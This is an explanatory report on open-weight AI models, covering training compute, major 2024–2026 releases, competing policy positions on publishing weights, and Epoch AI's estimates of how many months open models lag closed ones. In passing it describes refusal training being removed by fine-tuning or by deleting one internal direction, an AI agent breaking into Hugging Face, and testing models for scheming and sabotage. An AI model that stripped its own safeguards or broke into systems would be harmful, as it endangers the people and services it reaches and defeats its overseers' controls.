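# Open-weight AI models: their lag behind the frontier, the cost of catching up and the politics of safety warnings

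## What open-weight models are and why they are disputed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, as OpenAI does with GPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies and match the leading American closed models after a lag of some months. Researchers, businesses and governments disagree about whether companies should keep publishing weights as models grow more capable. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about measurable facts.

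### Weights, training and computing power

A language model is a calculation that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and estimates how probable each possible next token is. Repeating this step many times produces a paragraph or a computer program. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers by which the calculation multiplies its inputs at each stage. They are random before training. The developer then runs the model on an enormous amount of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the weights contain what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and Python.

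Developers call this stage pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the same weights further so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and declines dangerous requests. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Post-training alone can improve a model considerably. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the company's earlier Kimi K3 with far more computing power used for post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

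Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For pre-training, engineers usually estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Each parameter costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters in use, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Reinforcement learning comes on top of that, and outsiders find it much harder to estimate.

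Running a finished model doesn't change its weights and takes only two operations per parameter for each token. Most large models also use fewer than half of their parameters at a time, because a design called a "mixture of experts" sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Kimi K3 uses 16 out of 896, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

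This saves arithmetic but not memory, since the next token may need any of the other experts. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the Taiwanese news site TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), or roughly four and a half bits per parameter. Anyone may download it, but few people own a machine that can run it. People with a single graphics card have to use smaller open-weight models.

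### Between a service and open source

When a company offers an AI model as a service, the user sends text to the company's computers and gets text back. The company can see and filter the traffic, refuse a customer or replace the model at any time. If the company publishes the weights, users can have their own copy of the model. Amazon offers its Ergo model both ways. Customers can call it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and run them on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

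People often loosely call such models "open source". Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which a programmer can rebuild it. Weights are more like the finished program, although anyone who has them can still change them by further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-weight" for most of the leading public models because their developers hold back the training data and the full training process. Moonshot AI was fairly generous with Kimi K3, publishing a technical report and three pieces of its training software along with the weights, according to *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The article does not list the training data among the released material.

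A fully open model is one whose weights, training data and code are all public. The usual examples are Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, and the Olmo series from the Allen Institute for AI. Unlike weights alone, the data allows outsiders to check what a model learned from, including whether questions from a later test were already in its training text, and to retrain the model from scratch if they have enough money.

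Some open-weight licences also set conditions on use. The licence for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allows private use, modification and commercial use, but an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must go through a security review before it offers the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and publicly argues for them, recommends in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) treating openness as a gradient that depends on licence terms, access to data and the cost of running the model.

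### What publication allows, and why nobody can undo it

The clearest benefit is privacy. A hospital or bank can run the model in its own building, without sending records to another company and, if necessary, without an internet connection. It can also adapt the model by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on its own examples, for instance in a language that the big companies serve badly. Outside researchers benefit too, because some research on how models work requires access to the weights and the model's internal activity, which a service does not give. Amazon (2026), announcing Ergo, said customers want the control to choose their hardware and train on their own data.

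The same freedom extends to safeguards. A company that runs a closed model trains it to refuse certain requests, screens inputs and outputs, looks for patterns of abuse and closes accounts. Once the weights are public, the refusal training is the only safeguard sure to come with the model, and further training can weaken or undo it. Tse and colleagues note that this can happen by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless material. It can also be done deliberately, and one skilled team can then post the altered version for people with no technical skill to download and use.

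Few people can fine-tune the largest open-weight models, because this takes a lot of hardware and expertise. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models that they host, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers can override the safeguards this way too, although the company can see the customer's account and close it.

A developer that has published weights can take no such step. It can delete the original download page, but thousands of machines may already hold copies. If it corrects a flaw, the correction reaches only those who choose to install the new version. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue a company it can identify, but cannot be enforced against an anonymous person. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse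 of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the models spread irreversibly across borders and their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Permanence also appeals to users, since a business that has built its products on downloaded weights need not worry that the supplier will withdraw the model or change how it behaves.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, so it has to take precautions beforehand. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened it more widely as a service, and published the weights last, after two additional weeks of safety evaluation. Moonshot AI says it cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Both accounts come from the companies. Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI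 also co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which presents Z.ai's staged release as an example to follow.

### The main releases since 2024

In July 2024 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, published Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an accompanying essay that open release was the way forward for AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In an analysis that month, collected on its *Open-weight models* page, the research group Epoch AI judged that R1 rivalled o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

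Several releases in the second half of 2026 intensified the dispute. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as Meta's, but Moonshot conceded that it still trailed the best closed models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai followed on 28 August with GLM-5.3, a model for programming, long tasks and cybersecurity. Z.ai is the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) explains. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November.

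On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. It is the first open-weight model that Amazon has developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models, including ones from Mistral in France and the American chipmaker Nvidia.

Moonshot AI and Z.ai each sold their 2026 models as a service for a week or more before publishing the weights. A model can therefore have two release dates, and anyone who measures how quickly open models follow closed ones has to choose which date to use.

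### The questions in dispute

The lag of open models depends on how one defines the frontier and measures distance from it. Here, the frontier means the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date, excluding the stronger models that companies keep for their own use. Capability is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Ergo solved 74.2 percent of the tasks at the first attempt. Developers can prepare for a public benchmark, knowingly or not, so some testers use held-out benchmarks, whose questions stay private.

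The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the day the weights became public and finds that several leading releases were two to six months behind. Other tests give longer lags. The choice of test matters for policy because a rule that binds only closed models gains little time if the lag is short, while a longer lag gives defenders more months to prepare for an ability before it is available in open weights, which cannot be withdrawn.

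People also disagree about why the followers appear to catch up with less training compute than the leaders used. One explanation is better engineering. Moonshot AI credits new designs and training methods with making Kimi K3 about two and a half times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into capability. Another is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the technique under that name in 2015 as a way to compress a large network into a small one. A developer can distil a rival's closed model without access to its weights, by sending it a great many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. American companies can try to detect and block customers who harvest answers on a large scale, but they have no comparable defence against good engineering,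 so what they could do about the followers depends partly on how much each explanation contributes.

Opponents of releasing a model tend to ask what a malicious person could do with it, while defenders tend to ask how much harm it would add beyond what existing models and tools already permit. This added harm is called the marginal risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is hard to estimate, and a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each looked acceptable by itself. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone other than the developer has modified the model.

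Companies that sell closed models are among those who warn about open ones, and restricting open models would remove some of their cheapest competitors. Companies on the other side have interests too. Moonshot AI and Z.ai want users and influence abroad, and Amazon rents out the computers on which people run open models. Critics who accuse the closed-model companies of exaggerating need separate evidence that the companies profit from the warnings and that the warnings are wrong.

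## The main positions on releasing powerful models openly

Most people who write about open-weight models take one of four positions. Some want companies to keep publishing weights, and think much of the alarm protects the sellers of closed models. Others would keep the most capable models closed for a time, so that defenders can prepare before everyone has them. A group of American policy writers worries less about openness than about the best open models being Chinese. And some developers and researchers would test each model before deciding whether to release it. Several writers hold parts of two positions.

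### The case for open release

Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu made this case to a general audience in June 2026 in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They published it in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, after the media outlets they approached turned it down. The US government had just begun to intervene more actively in AI. A new executive order provided for reviews of AI models, and the government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced ones. Lambert and Xu feared that the next rules would restrict or ban open models, perhaps by accident.

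Lambert and Xu argue from the history of open-source software, whose economic benefit they put at more than $8 trillion. The free software movement began at MIT in 1983, when universities had to pay or negotiate with companies such as Xerox even to improve a printer. Students now learn to program with free tools, and the first version of Facebook ran on them. Linux, a free operating system that runs more than 90 percent of cloud computing, gave companies an alternative to Microsoft Windows. They expect open-weight models to do the same for AI. They call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, and complain that Anthropic makes its most advanced model less capable when a customer uses it to improve someone else's model. Startups and universities that want an alternative can turn only to open models.

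On security, Lambert and Xu say that running a model on one's own machines protects privacy, and that engineers can train unwanted behaviour such as censorship out of an open model and fix bugs in the software that runs it. They also warn that restrictions discouraging American developers would lead other countries to adopt Chinese models, because much of the world wants open models whatever Washington decides. American startups already use Chinese models. Lambert and Xu therefore want the government to support American open models.

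The comparison with software works better for competition than for security. A programmer can read the Linux source code, find a faulty line and correct it, but nobody can do that with trillions of weights. Outsiders have to find a model's flaws by experiment, though the experiments have taught researchers a good deal. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, credits open weights with showing how shallow refusal training is. One team found that it could switch off a model's refusals by removing a single direction, or pattern, from the model's internal activity.

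Florian Brand's *The Myth of unsafe Open Source AI* (2026) argues, in Lambert's summary, that people regularly get past the guardrails of closed models and have already caused many harms that way, while the dangers of open-weight models remain hypothetical. If he is right, keeping weights private prevents less harm than it seems to.

Mark Zuckerberg had made a business version of the argument two years earlier in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the essay that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that developers want to adapt their own models, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta wanted the same freedom after having to build its phone apps under Apple's rules. It could give models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Zuckerberg also thought that open models would be safer, since more people could examine them and large institutions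 could use them to keep smaller bad actors in check. He doubted that secrecy would keep American models from China, because its spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

Those reasons depended partly on Meta's interests, which could change. Meta has since released closed models too. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of key open-weight releases that runs to August 2026 and lists no Meta model after Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg's arguments may still be good, but a business that relies on a company's free models has no guarantee that the company will release another.

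Lambert is more cautious when writing alone than in his article with Xu. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published by Interconnects in April 2026, he responded to people who feared an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. He recalled similar alarms over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and objected to turning a worry about one ability into a policy on all open models. He called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a blessing, because it lets people watch a new ability at the frontier before it spreads. He wrote that the best attackers would get better tools but that "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager", and guessed that running a model of the Mythos class would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day.

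He still accepts that misuse for hacking may turn out to be a red line, beyond which publishing weights becomes "morally grey". Part of his reassurance soon went out of date. In April he put the largest open models at around one trillion parameters, but Kimi K3 came out in July with nearly three times as many. High running costs also do little to stop a government or a rich criminal group.

The strongest evidence against this position would be a serious harm that depended on public weights and that the owner of a closed model could have stopped. Image generators already provide an example. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper draws on observations by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks images of child sexual abuse. Offenders prefer open models for making such images because the models work offline, with almost nobody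 to moderate them. Lambert himself says that open image models crossed a red line by letting people make sexual deepfakes of others without consent. Anyone who calls the dangers of openness hypothetical therefore has to limit the claim to models that write text and code.

### The case for delay

People who want to hold back the most capable models argue first that a mistaken release cannot be undone. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, stresses in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that publication is permanent, and adds that thousands of models without guardrails already circulate. It warns the European Union not to assume that arguments about open-source software also hold for advanced AI models.

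The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) examined the same problem in 2024. NTIA's *Public Safety* states that the measures a company can take against people who try to get past a closed model's safeguards, such as moderating the data they send, do not work reliably on a model whose weights are public. The agency also noted that attackers can practise on open models and use what they learn against closed ones, because the two share some properties. It recommended monitoring the risks, and did not conclude that the government should restrict open weights at the time.

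Some leading figures at closed-model companies have argued against releasing powerful models openly. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* in March 2023 that open-sourcing AI made no sense if you expected it to become extremely powerful, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share as much as it once did.

Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. In 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, so that they could prepare their defences before the public got the model. Thinking Machines compares this with responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw tells the manufacturer privately and waits for a fix before making it public. The comparison also explains why many people on this side ask for a delay rather than permanent secrecy, since a model is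 less dangerous to software owners once they have fixed the flaws it can find.

Biology is harder, since no software update protects people from a new pathogen. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, credits Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a different remedy. When models become dangerous enough in a field like biology, developers can leave certain branches of science out of the training text of open models, which would still be useful for much else.

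However, a company's restraint binds only that company. CEPS (2026), another Brussels think tank, points out that holding back a closed model works only until open models catch up, because people can then run the same ability without guardrails. CEPS expects this soon. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford University puts the top closed model only 3.3 percent ahead of the top open one on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Supporters of delay therefore need a norm or law that also covers open developers, and most of the important ones are American or Chinese. CEPS asks whether the EU has any power to bring about such a norm or law.

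When a company restricts a model to chosen partners, it also leaves out many of the people who maintain and defend important software. According to antirez, volunteers outside such programmes find fewer security bugs than they could with access, so the restriction helps create the danger it is meant to prevent. Lambert thinks it is untenable for the world to rely on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and divert money and attention from fixing the weak systems that make AI-enabled attacks so harmful.

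None of this matters much if the delay protects people. The position would be hard to defend if attackers could get at closed models anyway, or if defenders left known flaws unrepaired during the months they had gained. There is some evidence that attackers could get access. Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) mentions in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that hobbyists on the chat service Discord got into Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. But a company can cut off this kind of access, as long as the intruders have not copied the model's weights.

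### Chinese open models as a strategic problem

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* observes that American companies keep even their older models closed, while China appears to share its best. An American business that wants a strong model of its own therefore often ends up with a Chinese one. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* says that Washington fears Chinese open models while American startups like them. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, switched from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money.

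Fedasiuk and the business writer Ben Thompson both accept that Chinese open models are a problem for the United States and want strong American ones. Neither proposes a ban. They disagree about what the Chinese companies have done wrong and how much it threatens the leading American labs.

#### Fedasiuk: punish the fraud

Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser on China, was writing in August 2026, soon after the release of Kimi K3. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just threatened to sanction Chinese companies that built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk begins by defending distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of other models. He writes that every AI company does this and that no government could enforce a ban, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. A ban that worked, he argues,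 would protect two or three leading companies from competition with all other developers. He also thinks distillation explains less of China's recent progress than many in Washington believe, so stopping it would slow the Chinese companies but not halt them.

Fedasiuk objects to the deception that some companies use to get a rival model's answers. Breaking a user agreement is usually a civil matter, but a company that invents identities and builds special software to escape detection while harvesting a rival's outputs may be committing computer fraud and wire fraud. Copyright offers little help because American law does not protect text without a human author, so Fedasiuk prefers trade secret law. Individual answers are not secret, since any paying customer can buy them, but he argues that the secret is the model's behaviour across millions of conversations, which outsiders can extract only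 by systematic effort. He cites no court that has accepted this reading.

He uses "freeriding" in his title to mean that American companies spend billions on research, while Chinese companies take part of the result by fraud, give it away and undercut the Americans in markets where price matters. He compares this to what happened in steel, solar panels and shipbuilding. He also worries about weights that someone has tampered with in ways an audit can't reliably find, user data on servers that fall under China's intelligence law, and help for malicious users. The worry about servers applies only to people who use a Chinese company's own service.

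Fedasiuk wants the government to start by learning to verify the accusations. The evidence so far has come from the companies that say they are the victims, and he wants CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or an equivalent independent body to check it. He thinks the government should then sanction the companies it catches, for example by cutting them off from American cloud services and capital. He wants the sanctions as a deterrent, since he knows they can't withdraw weights already published. The government should impose them only for theft and never for technical success, so they wouldn't apply to a company that had learned only from the open internet or from deliberately open models.

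Fedasiuk would also require AI services in the United States to disclose which base model they use and where they process data, on what he calls a "nutrition label". Finally, he wants the government to fund American open-weight models. It could pay for computing time and a shared stock of training data, and the Pentagon could promise in advance to buy services built on the models, as it once did for the first expensive computer chips.

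He concedes that determined companies will work through middlemen in other countries and that startups short of money will ignore the labels. He puts the main responsibility for stopping extraction on the American labs, whose services he calls "embarrassingly porous". He argues that protecting Anthropic and OpenAI from theft is a national interest, but "protecting them from competition is not".

Michael Sobolik takes a tougher position in *America's NIMBY Problem*. He is responding to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who wants companies to treat improper distillation as a breach of contract and settle it in court. Sobolik thinks individual lawsuits can't match a campaign backed by Beijing, and that the aim should be to deter the next attack. He admits that real deterrence could hurt thousands of small American businesses that rely on free or cheap models.

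#### Thompson: the leading labs will be fine

In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026) expects the leading labs to do well without protection. Thompson separates the cost of creating a model from the cost of running it. A company that downloads Kimi K3 avoids the first but still pays the second. In July, Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, half what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 reportedly uses significantly more tokens to reach an answer, and at those prices its output is no cheaper once it needs twice as many.

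Thompson argues that for many tasks, buyers will soon treat a correct answer as a commodity, like a barrel of oil, and every seller will get the same price for it. He imagines three suppliers that can each produce ten units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If buyers want 25 units at $20, they have to buy five from the most expensive supplier, so the price settles at $20. The cheapest supplier then earns $100 above its running costs and the middle one earns $50. The most expensive only covers its running costs, so it can't pay for research or repay its debts.

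In such a market the company with the lowest cost per correct answer wins, and Thompson thinks this will be Anthropic or OpenAI. Their models are the most capable and need fewer tokens, and they serve enormous numbers of customers. By the time a follower reaches a given level of ability, the two companies have spent months making that level cheaper to provide. Thompson believes Chinese models seem cheap only because computing power is scarce, which lets the American companies charge far more than their costs.

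He gives no figures for what any company spends on an answer, so this is an informed guess. He also assumes in his example that every supplier needs a profit. In the same article, he says China wants AI to be cheap because that would help its robotics and other physical industries. Government-backed suppliers might sell at a loss for years.

Thompson's remedy for the dependence on China is almost the reverse of Fedasiuk's. American makers of open models obey the terms of service of Anthropic and OpenAI, which forbid them to distil, so they learn from Chinese models instead. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, for instance, used data from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of training its own model. Thompson calls this distilling the distillation. He wants Congress to declare that collecting data to train models is fair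 use, and to forbid terms of service that ban distillation, at least for American companies.

A government could in principle adopt Thompson's law and still punish foreign companies for setting up fake accounts. But Fedasiuk regards the behaviour of the leading models as a trade secret, and the law would take away much of the labs' power to keep it from American competitors.

Thompson sees cybersecurity as the one reason to be afraid. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails kept the site's security staff from using closed American models to investigate, so they turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, draws a similar lesson from an attack that users of a closed model had set off unintentionally. Thompson concludes that defenders need the best models too. He blames the Trump administration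 for the limits on using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for security work, and he would loosen them.

Fedasiuk's plan would lose much of its purpose if Chinese companies could have come almost as far without deception, and he partly admits that they could. Thompson's view would be harder to defend if the leading labs kept losing business to open models after computing power was no longer scarce.

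### Release that depends on testing

Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, according to Willison (2026), in *Inkling*. The company thinks that strong open models prevent a few labs from monopolising the knowledge of how to train AI. It also thinks that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe. At each point, Thinking Machines proposes, a developer should choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. In practice this means the following steps:

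1. Test what the model can do. The developer and outside experts find out which harmful tasks it can complete and how easily people could use it for them.
2. Remove the safeguards and test again. The developer fine-tunes a copy to obey harmful requests and measures what that copy can do.
3. Compare the results with models that people can already download. A model that is no more capable than those may still add risk if it makes a harmful ability easier to use, for instance because it is easy to customise or works with images and sound.
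4. Try to reduce dangerous knowledge, either by filtering the training text or by further training. The company treats this as research and not yet as a dependable safeguard.
5. Widen access in stages. Selected defenders first use the model through a monitored service. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings. The public gets monitored access before anyone publishes the weights.
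6. Stop wherever the evidence runs out. The stages need not end in open weights, but a model that is too risky today may become acceptable when defences improve.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and its smaller version for knowledge and practical skill in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also tested them for general misuse and with harmful prompts, which covered 17 languages and included pictures and sound. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested it for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs of scheming and sabotage. The copies without safeguards gave users no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

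That was a fairly easy case, since neither model was among the most capable at the time. The company says that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier, and removing dangerous knowledge would then matter much more. Removal may work for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental results that a model has to read somewhere. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering such documents out of the training text lowered scores on tests of harmful ability and left unrelated abilities intact. A strong model might still work out what the developer had removed. Removal looks less promising for hacking, since Lambert guesses that most hacking ability comes from being extremely good at programming, the skill many customers want most.

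Others have proposed similar systems for whole countries or industries. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It found that safety practices vary widely among developers, who have no common standard for deciding when to release a model. Alex Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, complain that governments from Brussels to Beijing promote open AI while doing little about its risks. China's policy may be changing. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see it moving towards security reviews for frontier models and restricting the most sensitive ones to domestic use.

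The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a pass. Thinking Machines does not specify what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Two conscientious developers could therefore follow all six steps and make opposite decisions. Comparing a new model with existing open models can also let risk build up gradually, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, because every release raises the baseline of what people can already download. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model without testing it, the careful developer's restraint achieves very little.

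Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models that stay on the company's computers, and its framework recommends this kind of access as a stage between closed and open. Axios reports that the company is currently focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The company's tests of Inkling involved four outside groups, which is reassuring, but Willison found the document describing the model much shorter than he expects from American labs. If a model passed such tests and people then used its weights in a major attack they could not have carried out without the model, the approach would lose credibility.

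### What each position assumes

Much of the disagreement rests on assumptions that can be checked against evidence. The strategic position has two rows in the table because Fedasiuk's plan to punish fraud and Thompson's plan to legalise distillation rest on different beliefs. Some entries are implied by an argument rather than stated outright.

| Position | Lag | Cost | Danger | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
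| Publish weights | Open models stay some months behind, which leaves time to notice new dangers | Open models save users money, but the largest are too expensive for most attackers to run | Mostly no worse than that of closed models, with hacking as a possible exception | Restrictions would protect a duopoly |
| Delay the strongest models | Long enough for defenders to prepare, but too short for voluntary restraint to last | Misuse becomes much easier once the weights are public | Severe in some fields, and impossible to undo | The warnings reflect real danger, even when they come from companies that profit from closed models |
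| Punish fraud | Extraction shortens it, though Chinese companies would progress without it | Chinese companies save on research that American companies paid for | Tampered weights, exposed data and misuse | Chinese companies want market share, and American labs may stretch the meaning of "distillation attack" |
| Legalise distillation | The leading labs stay months ahead and use the time to cut costs | Copying makes models cheaper to develop, but not to run | Mainly hacking, if defenders lack equally good models | The leading labs want to keep their prices and control, and China wants AI to be cheap |
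| Test before release | Matters most when a model nears the frontier, where there is little to compare it with | Developers can afford thorough tests and a staged release | Tests can measure it well enough before the weights are public | Developers will act on bad results even when it costs them business |

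## How many months behind open models are on public benchmarks

On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points on an index of general AI ability, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The capability gap, or difference in points, was 31 on that date. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, and that delay is the lag.

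The capability gap and the lag can change independently. A stronger closed model widens the gap on the day it comes out but doesn't change the lag of existing open models, which is counted from the date closed models first reached the same level. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, even if the closed-model companies release nothing.

A single benchmark is a poor guide to either measure over several years. Once the best models score nearly 100 percent, their scores no longer show which is better, and nobody has run most of the old models on the new tests. The main estimates therefore use indexes that combine many benchmarks into one scale.

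### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

The best documented of these is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its technical paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), adapts item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. If enough students took more than one exam, a statistician can work out which exams were harder and adjust everyone's marks.

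As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together using only benchmark results, not a model's release date, developer or training compute. It then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

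A point on this scale has no meaning by itself, but the formula can turn it back into test scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by programming, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model with 145.4 points should solve half of either. A model with eight more points should score about 65 percent on WeirdML and 84 percent on ARC-AGI. The same eight-point gap can therefore look small or large depending on which benchmark a company reports.

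In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to estimate how far open-weight models had lagged since the start of the year. It went through every day from 1 January to 28 May as follows:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available on that day.
2. Allow for chance. The researchers drew new sets of results at random from the full set of benchmark scores, so that some results appeared twice and others dropped out, and recalculated the index each time. Statisticians call these bootstrap samples. They show how much a model's score depends on which results happen to be in the data.
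3. Compare the open model with each earlier leader, always within the same sample. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, count it as having plausibly caught up.
4. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was one that the open model had plausibly caught up with. The lag is the number of days since then.

The lag averaged four months over all the days. The 5 percent rule favors open models, since an open model can lose the comparison in 94 percent of the samples and still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

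Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 shows where the extra time comes from. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, which was better than GPT-5 but worse than the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind on its first day. The lag falls to two and a half months if the bootstrap samples also allow a tie with Gemini 3 Pro and with the slightly stronger versions of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI released in December, because the count then starts on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models.

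The generous rule is useful for finding out when open models might have caught up, and the strict one for when they probably had. The drawback of the generous rule is that a model with few benchmark results has a less certain score, so it can more easily come out ahead in one sample out of twenty.

The capability gap is simpler to calculate because it doesn't require deciding what counts as catching up. It averaged 8 points over the same days, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI would count an open model that equalled GPT-5 in April 2026 as less than eight and a half months behind, because GPT-5 stayed at the top until Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November 2025.

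Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, covered January 2023 to October 2025. It put the lag at 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the capability gap at 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The later estimate of the lag is about a month longer, but this may not mean that open models fell further behind, because the two studies averaged differently. The earlier study gave equal weight to every score level that open models had reached, while the later one gave equal weight to every day. The later figure also lies well within the earlier interval.

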